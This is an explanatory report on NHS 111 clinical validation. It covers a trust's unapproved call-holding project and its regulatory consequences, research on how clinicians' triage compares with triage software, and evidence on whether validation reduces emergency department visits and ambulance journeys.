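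A year earlier, Cro and Thomas wrote more bluntly that they "cannot conclude that patients were not harmed". They still advised against reviewing every case, because the work would be enormous and it would often be impossible to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the illness.

### The rules the trust broke

NHS England's 2014 standards required NHS 111 to send an ambulance "without any delay or re-triage" when it identified a potentially life-threatening problem. NHS 111 had three minutes to ask a clinician about an ambulance disposition before passing it to 999. The trust then added 10 or 20 minutes of its own. Ambulance chief executives had asked the Department of Health for only three extra minutes to assess Red 2 calls, and just a few areas were testing this.

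The hold also affected how the trust measured its response times. Its data include a separate start time for held Red 2 calls, up to 10 minutes after the call joined the queue. Measured from that later time, an ambulance that arrived 17 minutes after the call joined the queue could appear to have taken seven minutes. BBC News' *South East Coast Ambulance 'failure' over NHS 111 calls* described this as dodging national targets.

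The project had almost no formal oversight. The group that devised it, which included executives, kept no minutes and did not report to any of the trust's safety committees. Nobody carried out a risk assessment, the board did not approve the project, and the medical director said she learned of it only after it had started. Managers told commissioners on 3 December that they planned to re-assess NHS 111 calls in a queue, but did not mention the extra 10 and 20 minutes. The commissioners asked no questions at the time.

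Three days after the launch, a clinical supervisor raised concerns with the trust's head of compliance, who took no action after hearing that the project would end in early January. The project was still running on 3 February, when commissioners noticed an incident labelled "Red 3", the trust's name for a held Red 2 call, which did not match any national category. A whistleblower sent an email on 17 February, and the trust stopped the project a week later at the commissioners' request.

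Elliott praised the commissioners for "timely and decisive action" once they had identified potential serious incidents. But the Patients Association, a charity, accused the commissioners of failing to monitor the contract and called NHS England's findings a "whitewash", according to Brighton and Hove News' *Ambulance triage report dubbed whitewash by patients group* (2015).

In October 2015 Monitor, which then regulated NHS foundation trusts, said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the trust had breached its licence. It added a licence condition that would allow it to change the trust's leadership if progress was too slow, and required reviews of the decision-making, the trust's governance and the effect on patients. The first review, by the consultancy Deloitte, found that the trust had not adequately assessed the project's impact on patients (BBC News' *'Fundamental failings' led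 to Secamb ambulance delays*, March 2016). The chair resigned and the chief executive took leave. Monitor said the decision-making had been "flawed from the outset". The trust's legal commitments and the licence condition stayed in place until 2020, when regulators decided the trust had fully complied (NHS England's *Removal of enforcement undertakings and additional licence condition*, 2020).

The regulators objected mainly to how the trust had carried out the project, not to clinicians re-assessing calls. Monitor's regional director said it was understandable that trusts wanted to find better ways of working. Ambulance services now also hold some Category 2 calls, but with NHS England's approval.

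### Was the delay worth it?

The trust hoped to free ambulances for sicker patients. It believed that NHS 111 patients were less ill on average, because ambulances took them to hospital 20% less often than 999 patients. Clinicians closed 4,279 of the held calls by telephone, or about 64 a day, which was just over 2% of the service's around 2,750 daily calls. Not sending ambulances to these patients would have helped a little during a very bad winter. But the trust never measured whether the sickest patients got help faster, although this was one of the project's aims.

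For every Red 2 ambulance saved, between four and five patients were held and then kept their original category. For Green 2, it was just under three. The trust held calls whether or not an ambulance was free, so some patients waited for a review when a crew could have been on its way. For others, the wait may have made little difference, since on a busy evening there might have been no ambulance to send.

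The 89 upgrades are the best evidence that the patients who were held benefited. Carson says nine of the upgraded patients were probably in cardiac arrest or close to it. But the upgrades do not justify the delay, because a clinician can find the same patients while an ambulance is travelling, as the trust's paramedics could have done in August 2014. Some of the nine may also have deteriorated during the wait. In the trust's data, a call's final category is the one in force when the first vehicle arrived, so the patient with the blood clot, whose call became Red 1 when their heart stopped, may be among the nine.

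The case for holding an ambulance was therefore much stronger for Green 2 than for Red 2. Clinicians closed more of the Green calls, found more patients among them who needed faster help, and were less likely to be delaying treatment for a stroke or heart attack. Paramedics told Carson that Green calls could take longer because they were more complex, which could keep a Red patient in the same queue waiting. The same reasoning supports today's focus on Category 3 and 4 dispositions, as long as the clinician rings reasonably soon.

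### Call-back times today

NHS England's current standard is for at least 90% of callers who need a clinician to speak to one within the agreed time. Some callers need a clinician "immediately", which in practice means within 20 minutes, and the rest have a longer limit. NHS England counts both groups together with people who accepted a call-back through NHS 111 Online. The measure covers everyone who needs a clinician, so it does not show how long callers wait for validation.

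Adding the groups together can hide delays to the most urgent callers. Suppose 20 out of 100 callers need a clinician within 20 minutes and the other 80 can wait longer. If the service reaches 78 of the 80 on time but only 12 of the 20, it scores 90% and meets the standard, even though eight of the most urgent callers waited too long. A call one minute late also counts the same as one five hours late.

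Clinicians assessed 7,833,500 NHS 111 calls in the year to March 2026, or about 21,500 a day, according to NHS England. If the call-back standard applied to all of these calls and every service just met it, about 2,150 callers a day (10%) would still wait longer than agreed. The real number would be lower because some callers speak to a clinician from the start. NHS England's published results cannot show whether anyone came to harm during a late call-back. The measure may change again, because NHS England has promised to set up an expert group on clinical call-backs during 2026.

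Ambulance response times probably do not include this wait either. Janet's paramedic rang after 25 minutes, before her request had gone to the ambulance service. If the ambulance then took 1 hour 51 minutes, the July average for Category 3, Janet would have been on the floor for about 2 hours 16 minutes after her NHS 111 call, but the published response time would leave out the first 25 minutes.

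A patient can also drop out of the process altogether. *NHS 111 calls closed in error could have harmed patients*, in the *Health Service Journal*, reported that almost 30 calls triaged as needing an ambulance had never reached the 999 service, and that two patients may have been harmed. The error may have had nothing to do with validation, but a validation queue adds another point at which someone can close a case by mistake. This is more dangerous than a delay because the case disappears from the clinicians' list, and the patient may go on waiting for an ambulance that nobody has requested.

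## Are clinicians' decisions more accurate than the algorithm's?

Callers whom a clinician rates as urgent are about twice as likely to go to hospital as callers whom the software rates as urgent. But clinicians also give low ratings to more of the patients who turn out to be seriously ill. Most of the evidence comes from *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025), which followed 98,946 NHS 111 calls in North West England. The software had referred these callers to an urgent care provider, not to an ambulance or an emergency department, so the results apply to validation only indirectly.

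The calls date from April 2019 to October 2020. A call handler took each caller through NHS Pathways, and a clinician, usually a nurse, from one of three providers then assessed the caller again using Odyssey. Each call therefore had two urgency ratings, which Sexton and colleagues put on a single scale: emergency, care within one hour, two hours, four to six hours, the same day, routine care, and self-care. They used hospital records to see what happened in the 24 hours after the clinician's assessment.

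In that time 18,769 patients (19%) attended an emergency department, and hospitals admitted 5,955 of them. Another 1,976 patients went straight to a ward. 59% of admitted patients went home within a day.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The table divides the calls at two hours. Sexton and colleagues give the totals and the number of urgent callers who attended, and the other counts were calculated by subtraction.

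| Rating | Attended an emergency department | Did not attend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: within two hours | 14,616 | 55,812 | 70,428 |
| Software: less urgent | 4,153 | 24,365 | 28,518 |
| Clinician: within two hours | 9,188 | 10,796 | 19,984 |
| Clinician: less urgent | 9,581 | 69,381 | 78,962 |

Researchers use three measures to summarise a table like this:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients who attended that had an urgent rating. It was 78% for the software (14,616 out of 18,769) and 49% for the clinicians.
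- **Specificity** is the share of patients who did not attend that had a less urgent rating. It was 30% for the software and 87% for the clinicians.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of patients with an urgent rating who attended. It was 20.8% for the software and 46.0% for the clinicians.

A service can raise its sensitivity by rating more callers as urgent. If it rated everyone as urgent, sensitivity would be 100%, specificity would be zero, and the positive predictive value would be 19%, the share of all callers who went to an emergency department. The software's 20.8% is barely higher, so a two-hour rating from it was almost no help in predicting which of these callers would go.

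A change to the software can have the same kind of effect. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire during the first wave of the pandemic. They recorded whether NHS 111 arranged an ambulance or an urgent assessment for each patient, and whether the patient died or needed organ support within 30 days. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 86% after new versions of the software came into use in June 2020, while specificity fell from 63% to 52%. NHS 111 therefore caught more of the sickest patients partly by treating more of the others as urgent. The later period had only 98 of these outcomes, so the size of the rise in sensitivity is uncertain.

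### Did clinicians sort callers better, or just set a higher bar?

Clinicians had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than the software at every time cut-off Sexton and colleagues used. At the six-hour cut-off, sensitivity for emergency department attendance was 93.5% for the software and 80.4% for the clinicians. Sensitivity for hospital admission was 94.1% and 81.5%, respectively. At the one-hour cut-off, specificity was 65.4% for the software and 97.7% for the clinicians.

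These differences could arise simply because clinicians are more reluctant to call anything urgent. A fairer test compares the two at a similar sensitivity. Of the patients who attended, clinicians had rated 80% at six hours or less, and the software had rated 78% at two hours or less. The software put 71% of all callers within its two-hour threshold, whereas the clinicians probably put about half within their six-hour threshold. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger set of 177,786 calls, in which the average clinician rated 53% of callers at six hours or less. That set includes calls that did not come through NHS 111, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clinicians sorted callers better and were not just more reluctant to call them urgent.

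Clinicians raised the software's urgency rating in 12% of calls, kept it in 15% and lowered it in 74%. Of the 11,263 callers the software had rated as needing care the same day, clinicians decided that 1,055 (9%) needed it within two hours. Clinicians were most likely to raise the rating for callers with chest pain or breathlessness. The 2023 paper did not include hospital records, so it could not show how many of these changes were right.

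At the two-hour line, clinicians rated 50,444 fewer callers as urgent than the software did, including 2,911 fewer of the patients whom hospitals went on to admit. That is about 16 fewer urgent ratings for patients who were not admitted for every admitted patient who lost one. Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harm to admitted patients may often be small, because about two-thirds of those whom clinicians put below the two-hour line still had a rating of four to six hours.

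### The sickest patients

Emergency department staff rate patients' urgency again when they arrive, and Sexton and colleagues had this rating for 86% of those who attended. Staff placed 3,003 patients in the top two groups, "very urgent" and "immediate resuscitation". The software had rated 52.5% of these patients as needing care within an hour, while clinicians had rated only 23.2% that way. This is the study's best result for the software, because delay is most dangerous for patients who need resuscitation.

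The software did well here mainly because it gave so many people a one-hour rating. It gave that rating to 52.5% of the sickest patients, only slightly more than the 46.5% of all patients who attended. Clinicians gave it to 23.2% of the sickest and 19.0% of all who attended, so neither was good at singling out the sickest patients by telephone.

Clinicians were more accurate than the software with milder cases. Among patients whom hospital staff considered standard or non-urgent on arrival, clinicians had rated 24.6% as needing care the same day or later, while the software had rated 7.6% that way.

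### When clinicians rate a patient too low

Sexton and colleagues counted a call as potential under-triage if the clinician had given the patient longer than six hours and, within 24 hours, either a hospital admitted the patient or emergency department staff rated them as very urgent or worse. This applied to 1,725 calls, or 1.7% of the total.

The 1.7% is a share of all calls, including those that clinicians rated as urgent and so could not have under-triaged. If about half of callers got a rating longer than six hours, clinicians under-triaged 3% to 4% of that half. The share is much higher among the sickest patients. Of the 3,003 patients in the top two groups on arrival, clinicians had given 493 (16.4%) a rating longer than six hours. By the same definition, the software had under-triaged 159 (5.3%).

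Some of the 1,725 cases were probably not mistakes. Hospitals admitted 1,477 patients with a low rating, but 63% of them went home within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment. Others may have followed the clinician's advice to go to hospital if they got worse after the call. The lowest rating also included advice to contact a different service, so a clinician could have sent a patient somewhere suitable and still recorded no urgency.

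The count also misses some errors. It leaves out patients who went to hospital after 24 hours, and some patients whose rating on arrival was missing. Because Sexton and colleagues looked only at hospital use, a patient who stayed at home and died there would count as correctly rated.

The odds of a low rating followed by an admission were 66% higher for calls of under five minutes than for calls of 10 to 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 30% to 111%). Odyssey's rating depends on how many of its questions the clinician completes, and a clinician in a hurry may leave some out. This is a reason to worry about services that meet their coverage targets with very brief calls. The odds were also 71% higher between midnight and 6am than in the afternoon (32% to 121%). Tired or overstretched staff could explain this, but so could the 24-hour window. A patient told at 2am that a GP can wait until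 morning may see one that day and go on to hospital within the window.

The evidence for both links is limited because they appear clearly only when under-triage is measured by admissions. When Sexton and colleagues used the urgency rating on arrival instead, short calls had no extra risk (an odds ratio of 1.01), and the increase at night was small enough to be due to chance. Calls of more than 20 minutes had lower odds of under-triage with that measure.

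Children under five made up 36.5% of the 493 very urgent patients with low ratings, but only about a fifth of callers in the 2023 data. Sexton and colleagues found no clear effect of age on this measure after adjusting for symptoms and other factors. High temperature, a common reason for parents to ring, was a risk factor. The provider and the individual clinician mattered more than anything about the patient.

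### Patients act on what the clinician tells them

Attendance is a poor way to check a clinician's rating, because the clinician's advice affects who attends. Suppose the clinicians had no skill and picked 20% of callers at random to rate as urgent. If 46% of those callers then went to an emergency department because a nurse had told them to hurry, and 12% of the rest went anyway, the clinicians' rows in the table above would look almost exactly as they do. This effect inflates the software's apparent accuracy much less, because a clinician had replaced its rating by the time most callers decided what to do.

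The clinicians were not choosing at random, but the table cannot show how much of their advantage came from skill and how much from patients following the advice they were given. Admission is a somewhat better check, because hospital doctors make that decision. Hospitals admitted 18.0% of the patients whom clinicians had placed in the two-hour category, compared with 9.2% of those the software had placed there. But a patient who stays at home on a clinician's advice usually can't be admitted.

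The urgency rating on arrival allows a stricter test, since it compares only patients who got to an emergency department. Among patients the clinicians had judged to need care within two hours, hospital staff rated 21% as very urgent or worse, compared with 16% of those the clinicians had rated less urgent. The software's figures were 19% and 15%, so the clinicians were hardly better on this test. The test is probably unfair to them, because patients whom a clinician has told not to hurry may go to hospital only if they get worse, which makes the lower-rated group look sicker than it was at the time of the call.

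Attendance also doesn't always reflect need. Sexton and colleagues had complete records of how urgent the clinician thought each case was, but not of where the clinician sent the patient. If a GP saw a patient within two hours and treated a serious infection without sending them to hospital, that patient counts as a false alarm in the table, even though the urgent rating was right.

### The missing callers, the other software and the pandemic

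The sample leaves out the callers the software judged to be the clearest emergencies. NHS 111 sent about a quarter of its callers directly to emergency care at the time, but the study includes only callers it passed to an urgent care provider. This makes the software look worse than it is, just as an exam would look less useful if a researcher left out everyone with a top mark.

Lewis and colleagues' study of adults in Yorkshire gives some idea of how different the missing callers are. Hospitals admitted about 35% of the people NHS 111 sent an ambulance to, nearly four times the rate among callers in the North West whom the software judged to need a response within two hours. The rate was only 11% for people advised to attend an emergency department, partly because nearly a third of them did not go. These figures are from 2013 to 2017 and include advice from clinicians as well as call handlers.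 They suggest that the software separates patients much better across the full range of calls than in the middle of that range.

The clinicians also used different software, Odyssey, while the call handlers used NHS Pathways. The two programs ask different questions and describe urgency differently, so Sexton and colleagues had to match the NHS Pathways codes to Odyssey's levels by hand, with help from a clinician on the team. An NHS Pathways code might mean that the caller should contact primary care within six hours, which is a time limit for speaking to somebody rather than a prediction of a hospital visit. Call handlers might have done better with Odyssey, and nurses might have done worse with NHS Pathways. Sexton and colleagues accept that they cannot say how much of the difference comes from the software.

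OneAdvanced has a commercial interest in that question. Its *urgent and unplanned care* page lists Odyssey among its products. The 2025 study was part of Sexton's PhD, which the University of Warwick funded in collaboration with OneAdvanced, and the company supplied data for the study. Jeremy Dale, a co-author, is also a director at Advanced Health and Care. According to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis, and Dale supported the design and revised the manuscript but did not retrieve or analyse the data.

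The pandemic probably affects the comparison less. About a third of the study period fell after it began, when many people were avoiding hospitals. Lower attendance would reduce the positive predictive value of both ratings, since both apply to the same patients. The pandemic could still have changed the clinicians' advice, particularly for coughs and fevers.

### Clinicians who used NHS Pathways

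*Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on whether Odyssey explains the result. It covers 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2014 to 2017. A clinician, usually a nurse or paramedic, gave advice in about a quarter of these calls. The clinicians used NHS Pathways but could depart from its recommendation.

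The clinicians advised self-care in 31% of their calls, compared with 0.9% for call handlers working alone, and were less likely to recommend an ambulance or an emergency department. The children they sent to an emergency department were a little more likely to need a hospital bed, with an odds ratio of 1.2. If hospitals admitted 20% of the children sent by call handlers, they would admit about 23% of those sent by clinicians.

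More surprisingly, children kept away from hospital had lower odds of a later admission if a clinician had given the advice. Lewis and colleagues counted admissions within seven days that did not come through an emergency department visit in the first 48 hours. The odds were 30% lower after advice to use self-care and 32% lower after a referral to primary care. If clinicians were keeping children at home by taking more risks, these admissions should have been more common.

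But in Lewis and colleagues' study, the clinicians and call handlers did not assess the same children. Sexton and colleagues compared two ratings of each call, whereas Lewis and colleagues compared calls that involved a clinician with calls that did not. They adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, the time of the call and the broad type of problem, but not for how ill the child was. Call handlers may have referred puzzling but not very sick children to clinicians. The results therefore support, but do not prove, the idea that clinicians judge risk better, even when they use NHS Pathways.

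### What carries over to low-acuity validation

The same trade-off probably applies when clinicians validate Category 3 and 4 ambulances and ETC dispositions. A clinician who knows more than the call handler and is willing to accept some risk will spare many callers a trip, but will sometimes misjudge a patient who needed one. These studies provide no evidence that clinical training eliminates such misjudgements.

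These percentages do not apply to other groups of callers, because predictive values depend on how ill the callers are to begin with. Two studies of suspected Covid illustrate this. In Yorkshire, 3% of NHS 111 callers died or needed organ support within 30 days, compared with 11% of the ambulance callers in *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance*. Ambulance triage was much more sensitive, at 95% compared with 74%. Yet 3.5% of the ambulance callers who did not get an ambulance died or needed organ support, compared with 1.3% of the NHS 111 callers advised to use self-care or wait for a non-urgent assessment, because more of the ambulance callers were seriously ill. For the same reason, the 1.7% rate of potential under-triage is a poor guide to the risk of cancelling a Category 3 ambulance.

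Marincowitz and colleagues also found that repeat calls to NHS 111 are a warning sign that validating clinicians could use. Among patients who died or needed organ support, the odds of a low-urgency disposition on the first call were 77% higher for those who had contacted NHS 111 twice than for those who had contacted it once, and about four times as high for those with three or more contacts. They found the same pattern using the last call before the patient's collapse. Yorkshire's service received this finding so that it could take repeat calls into account.

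Hospital attendance is also the wrong test of an ambulance decision, since a patient like Janet may need an X-ray but not an ambulance. The London and West Midlands trial of 1998 and 1999 used a fairer test, because its panel judged whether patients had needed an ambulance.

Recent studies have not filled the gap. Wilson reports that 13% to 15% of Yorkshire's ambulance patients made contact again within 72 hours, depending on how deprived their area was. Those figures cover every category of call and do not separate out patients whose disposition a clinician had validated. *Outcomes of a state-wide virtual emergency department in Victoria, Australia* (2026) follows patients after remote assessment more directly, in over 100,000 consultations. About three-quarters of the patients did not need to go on to a physical emergency department, and 8.2% of those attended one within 48 hours. But the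 Victorian clinicians were running a virtual emergency department, not checking NHS Pathways dispositions.

A similar study would be possible in England. For a thesis on telephone advice from ambulance services, Coster linked the records of 2,521 patients to their contacts with other health services over the next three days. E20 and E27 count the ambulance and ETC callers who spoke to a clinician. To study validation in the same way, researchers would need to link the individual calls behind these counts to hospital and death records. They would also need each caller's original disposition and the clinician's decision, to compare patients whose ambulance was cancelled by a clinician with those whose ambulance still came.

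## Does validation reduce emergency department visits and ambulance journeys?

Validation probably reduces emergency department visits, but by much less than one visit for each reversal. Some callers would have ignored the advice to go to hospital, and others go even after a clinician has told them they don't need to. The evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from studies comparing callers who spoke to a clinician with callers who did not, and few of those callers had a disposition that NHS England would now expect a clinician to check.

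### How many visits does a reversal prevent?

The adult calls that Lewis and colleagues analysed in 2021 give a rough answer. They linked 3.6 million NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber, from 2013 to 2017, to records of major emergency departments. Of the callers who were sent an ambulance or told to go to an emergency department, 69% attended one within 48 hours. So did 8.5% of those advised to use primary or community care, and 18.2% of those advised to look after themselves. (The self-care group included people who had hung up before getting any advice, which may have raised its figure.)

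At these rates, if clinicians redirected 100 callers from an emergency department to primary care, 8 or 9 would still go to the department, compared with about 69 under the original advice, so the change would prevent about 60 visits. Advising self-care instead would prevent about 50. The GPs in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough redirected 1,074 callers in 2014, which would have prevented about 600 visits at the same rates.

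Even that may be too generous, because callers whom the software had sent to A&E probably had more worrying symptoms than those it had sent to a GP from the start, so more of them might go to A&E anyway. The people who ignore advice to attend are also likely to be those who feel least ill, and a clinician is more likely to redirect them. Redirecting them prevents no visits, because they would have stayed at home.

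Some visits made against advice are justified. Hospitals admitted 37% of the adults who attended after being advised to use primary care or self-care, almost the same share as among those who had been told to go or sent an ambulance (38%). Overall compliance with NHS 111's advice was only 49% in Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues' *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (2022), but that figure covers every kind of advice. Someone who is told to see a GP but feels better and stays at home counts as not complying, even though they add nothing to the hospital's work.

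### When the next service sends the patient on

A clinician who redirects a caller to a GP relies on the GP being available. Pilbery and colleagues followed calls in Bradford and Airedale that had ended with a primary care disposition. Of the callers who contacted primary care first, 58% did so within the time limit. Among those with a one-hour limit, the figure was 37%.

Contact with primary care did not always keep people out of hospital. About 42% of the emergency department attendances in the next 72 hours came after such contact. Some GPs will have examined the patient and found a good reason to send them in. Other patients will have got worse or been dissatisfied. In each case, the patient used two services instead of one. A few callers (1.9%) had more than five further contacts with the health service in those three days.

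More primary care appointments would reduce emergency department visits a little. *Modelling NHS England 111 demand for primary care services* simulated what would happen if every one of these callers got a primary care contact on time. Emergency department attendances fell by 12%, from about 9,340 to 8,230, and calls to 999 and repeat calls to 111 fell by more. But primary care had to provide almost 38,000 extra contacts, or about 34 for each emergency department visit avoided. That is an inefficient way to relieve hospitals, though the patients would presumably benefit from the appointments too.

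### Children's calls in Yorkshire and the Humber

The strongest evidence for clinical input is Lewis and colleagues' 2025 comparison of children's calls with and without a clinician. They checked whether each child went to a major emergency department within 48 hours.

They report that clinicians were 45 times as likely to recommend staying at home, and that families who got this advice from a clinician were around 36% less likely to go to hospital than those who got it from a call handler. Both figures come from odds ratios (45 and 0.64), and both make the differences sound larger than they are. Clinicians advised self-care about 33 times as often (31% of calls against 0.9%). Few families went to hospital after self-care advice (2,325 of 87,169, or 2.7%). At that rate, an odds ratio of 0.64 would mean roughly 2.6% went after a clinician's advice and 4% after a call handler's, or 14 fewer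 visits for every 1,000 children.

Parents' extra trust in clinicians accounts for few of the avoided visits. The advice itself matters far more, since about 79% of children told to attend an emergency department did so, whether the advice came from a clinician or a call handler, compared with 8% of those referred to primary care. Across all calls, 14.6% of children attended after a clinician's involvement and 21.6% after a call handler's, a difference of 70 visits per 1,000 calls.

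It is unclear how much of that difference the clinicians caused. Lewis and colleagues adjusted for the type of complaint, among other things, but used only five types. More than half of all calls were classed as "mixed/unclear", which could cover both a mild rash and a very ill baby. Complaints classed as urgent also made up 5.1% of call handlers' calls, against 2.6% of clinicians' calls. Lewis and colleagues repeated the analysis without incomplete records, and again after correcting calls that seemed to have the wrong type of adviser. The results held up, but neither check accounts for how ill the children were.

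A second possible bias is that a parent who gives up waiting for a clinician and drives to hospital is not counted in the clinicians' group. Lewis and colleagues excluded 2,303 calls that ended with a recommendation to speak to a clinician but had no record that this happened. The exclusion does not matter much, because even if every one of those children had gone to an emergency department, adding them to the clinicians' group would raise its attendance rate only from 14.6% to 15.4%.

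The results for callers who hung up are harder to interpret. About 11% of callers ended the call before getting a recommendation, and 29% of the children they called about went to an emergency department. The odds of going were 87% lower if a clinician had been involved. Lewis and colleagues suggest that clinicians reassured worried parents. Alternatively, parents who hung up on a call handler may have already decided to go, while those who stayed long enough to reach a clinician may have been in less of a hurry. The callers who hung up could account for a substantial part of the overall difference.

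The gap was much smaller for adults. In the 2021 study, 20.9% of adult callers attended an emergency department after speaking to a clinical adviser, compared with 21.7% after speaking only to a call handler. These figures are unadjusted, and clinical advisers may have taken the more complicated calls. Still, the difference was 8 visits per 1,000 calls for adults and 70 for children, which is a reason not to apply the children's result to everyone. Parents may ring more often for reassurance, which a nurse can give.

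An earlier summary of this work, NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *NHS 111 call handling in children and young people* (2024), reported that children were about 10 times more likely to get self-care advice from "paediatric clinical advisors". South Yorkshire was already using the evidence to support a wider roll-out of its clinical advisory service for children before the full paper came out in 2025. But according to that paper, the clinicians in the data were mainly paramedics and nurses with a range of backgrounds, so the study did not test a specialist children's team.

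### Out-of-hours calls in London

A smaller study found that clinical contact may mainly prevent less serious visits. In *Predictors of emergency department attendance following NHS 111 calls for children*, Wolters, Robinson and colleagues looked at 10,356 out-of-hours calls about children in three areas of north-west London between 2013 and 2015. Review by an NHS 111 clinical supervisor was associated with fewer emergency department attendances (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.97). If 15% of children would otherwise have attended, this odds ratio would lower the figure to about 12%.

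They also compared 7,458 children who got an appointment with an out-of-hours GP with 2,898 whose parents were advised to manage at home. After adjustment for the children's characteristics and symptoms, the results depended on the type of department:

| Type of attendance within 10 hours | Odds ratio for a GP appointment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency department | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
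| Minor injury unit | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| Major emergency department | 1.06 | 0.90 to 1.24 |

Steventon (2018), one of the researchers, offered an explanation in *NHS 111: Understanding the impact on urgent and emergency care*. Some parents want reassurance and would otherwise have gone to a minor injury unit, so talking to a GP is enough for them. Others are very worried, perhaps rightly, and will go to a major department whatever the GP says. This explanation fits the results, although the interval for major departments is wide enough to include a modest reduction. The Yorkshire study, however, did find fewer visits to major departments, the outcome that matters most to hospitals.

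The London and Yorkshire results may differ partly because the studies covered different patients. In London, Wolters and colleagues excluded every child whom NHS 111 had sent to an emergency department or passed to 999. Their GPs could reassure parents but had no emergency dispositions to reverse, and reversals probably produced most of the savings in Yorkshire. The London result is therefore weak evidence against validation.

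The London findings do not seem to have been published as a full journal article. *Emergency Department attendance by patients aged 0–15 years* (Robinson, Wolters and colleagues, 2016) was a conference abstract covering 32,398 calls. A second abstract appeared in *Clinical Medicine* in 2017, and the team posted the longer paper online in February 2018 as preliminary research, to invite comments. Lewis and colleagues still cited the 2017 abstract in 2025.

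### Ambulance journeys

Cancelling an ambulance prevents a journey more reliably than redirecting a caller prevents a hospital visit, because patients can still go to hospital against advice but cannot dispatch an ambulance themselves. They can, however, call again. If the paramedic cancels Janet's ambulance and she dials 999 an hour later because she has fallen again, a crew may still have to come, but the NHS 111 return will count her first call as one that needed no ambulance.

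Validation may prevent fewer emergency department visits than ambulance journeys. About 30% of the adults for whom NHS 111 sent an ambulance between 2013 and 2017 had no recorded visit to a major emergency department afterwards. Crews will have treated some of them at home and taken others straight to a ward. So cancelling 100 ambulances could prevent at most about 70 emergency department visits, and fewer if some patients travel there another way.

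In the children's study, clinicians decided to send an ambulance in 2.4% of calls and call handlers in 5.3%. After adjustment, the clinicians' odds of doing so were still half those of call handlers. Lewis and colleagues did not count how many ambulances set out. The 4% fall in journeys in the Category 2 pilots is closer to a direct measurement, but it applies to a different group of patients. There is no comparable figure for the Category 3 and 4 callers covered by NHS England's 95% target.

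### Clinician time and cost

Anderson and Roland's estimate that GPs could save £11,112 in four months assumed that every redirected caller would otherwise have gone to A&E and that none went after being redirected. If the GPs prevented about 600 visits instead, they would have saved roughly £30,000, at £49 a visit. The GPs cost £41,416, so the scheme would have lost nearly £12,000 and spent about £68 for each visit avoided. This is only a rough correction, since the attendance rates come from Yorkshire, but it shows how much the financial case depends on what callers do after the call.

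The supply of GPs may be a bigger constraint than money. NHS England told Pulse at the time that there were not enough GPs for them to take a leading role in triage. GPs who are answering calls also can't see patients in the out-of-hours clinic, where more than half of the redirected callers were sent. The NHS has nevertheless greatly expanded clinical input. Steventon reports that 23% of calls had a clinical assessment in January 2017 and 39.5% did a year later. The share is about 45% today.

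Choosing which calls to validate more carefully might make better use of the same staff. Lewis and colleagues suggest that clinicians could routinely review the problems that most often lead to unnecessary attendances. They also note that, across several studies, more specialised advisers tended to be less cautious and more accurate, emergency medicine consultants most of all. A service therefore has to weigh a consultant's better decisions against a nurse's greater availability and lower cost.

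Some of the benefit may be possible without a clinician. Egan and colleagues, who studied 16.6 million calls, proposed identifying the calls most likely to end in an unnecessary visit (BMJ press release, 2020). Call handlers could then spend longer explaining self-care to those callers or help them get a GP appointment. Services could also tell each call handler how many of their calls ended in such a visit.

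No one has yet done a proper cost-effectiveness study. Lewis and colleagues called for one in 2025, and the Health Economics Unit, an NHS analysis team, has prepared a framework for evaluating NHS 111 that marks the stages where clinicians are involved. Research published in 2026 has mostly dealt with related questions. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) studied adults in Bradford who hung up before anyone answered. It put the national figure for such calls at nearly 18% of 20.6 million a year. If a provider funds more clinicians by employing fewer call handlers, more callers could hang up before they receive a disposition for a clinician to validate.

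### Does NHS 111 cause crowding?

Emergency doctors have long complained that NHS 111 sends them too many patients. In January 2023 Adrian Boyle, then president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, told MPs that there was "a lack of clinical validation" and that improving NHS 111 was the key to managing people who could be looked after elsewhere. Patient Safety Learning's *‘Risk averse’ NHS 111 algorithm sends too many patients to A&E* summarises the criticism. Marshall (2026) wrote in *Is NHS 111 making Emergency Department overcrowding worse?* that many emergency medics still feared the service was contributing to overcrowding.

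When NHS 111 First began, *Is the rollout of NHS 111 First the right ‘treatment’* (Walsh, 2020) described the evidence that the service would relieve emergency departments as "scant".

Boyle did not blame NHS 111 for most of the crowding. Earlier in the same hearing, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that rising demand was "not the main part of the problem". He said the main problem was that patients who needed a bed could not leave the department because the wards were full. This is compatible with his view that NHS 111 sends too many people to hospital.

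His college has kept to that view. In a report with the APPG on Emergency Care, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, it acknowledged record attendances in 2024 but attributed the crowding to a lack of capacity (APPG on Emergency Care and Royal College of Emergency Medicine, 2025). Bed occupancy averaged 93.1% in 2025, against a safe limit of 85%, and nearly 13,000 beds held patients well enough to leave. When NHS England publicised trips to A&E for hiccups and ingrowing toenails that December, Vicky Price, president of the Society for Acute Medicine, called the emphasis on such visits a smokescreen. She said long delays "are not caused by minor ailments" (Society for Acute Medicine, *Emphasis on unnecessary A&E attendances “a smokescreen” says SAM president*, 2025).

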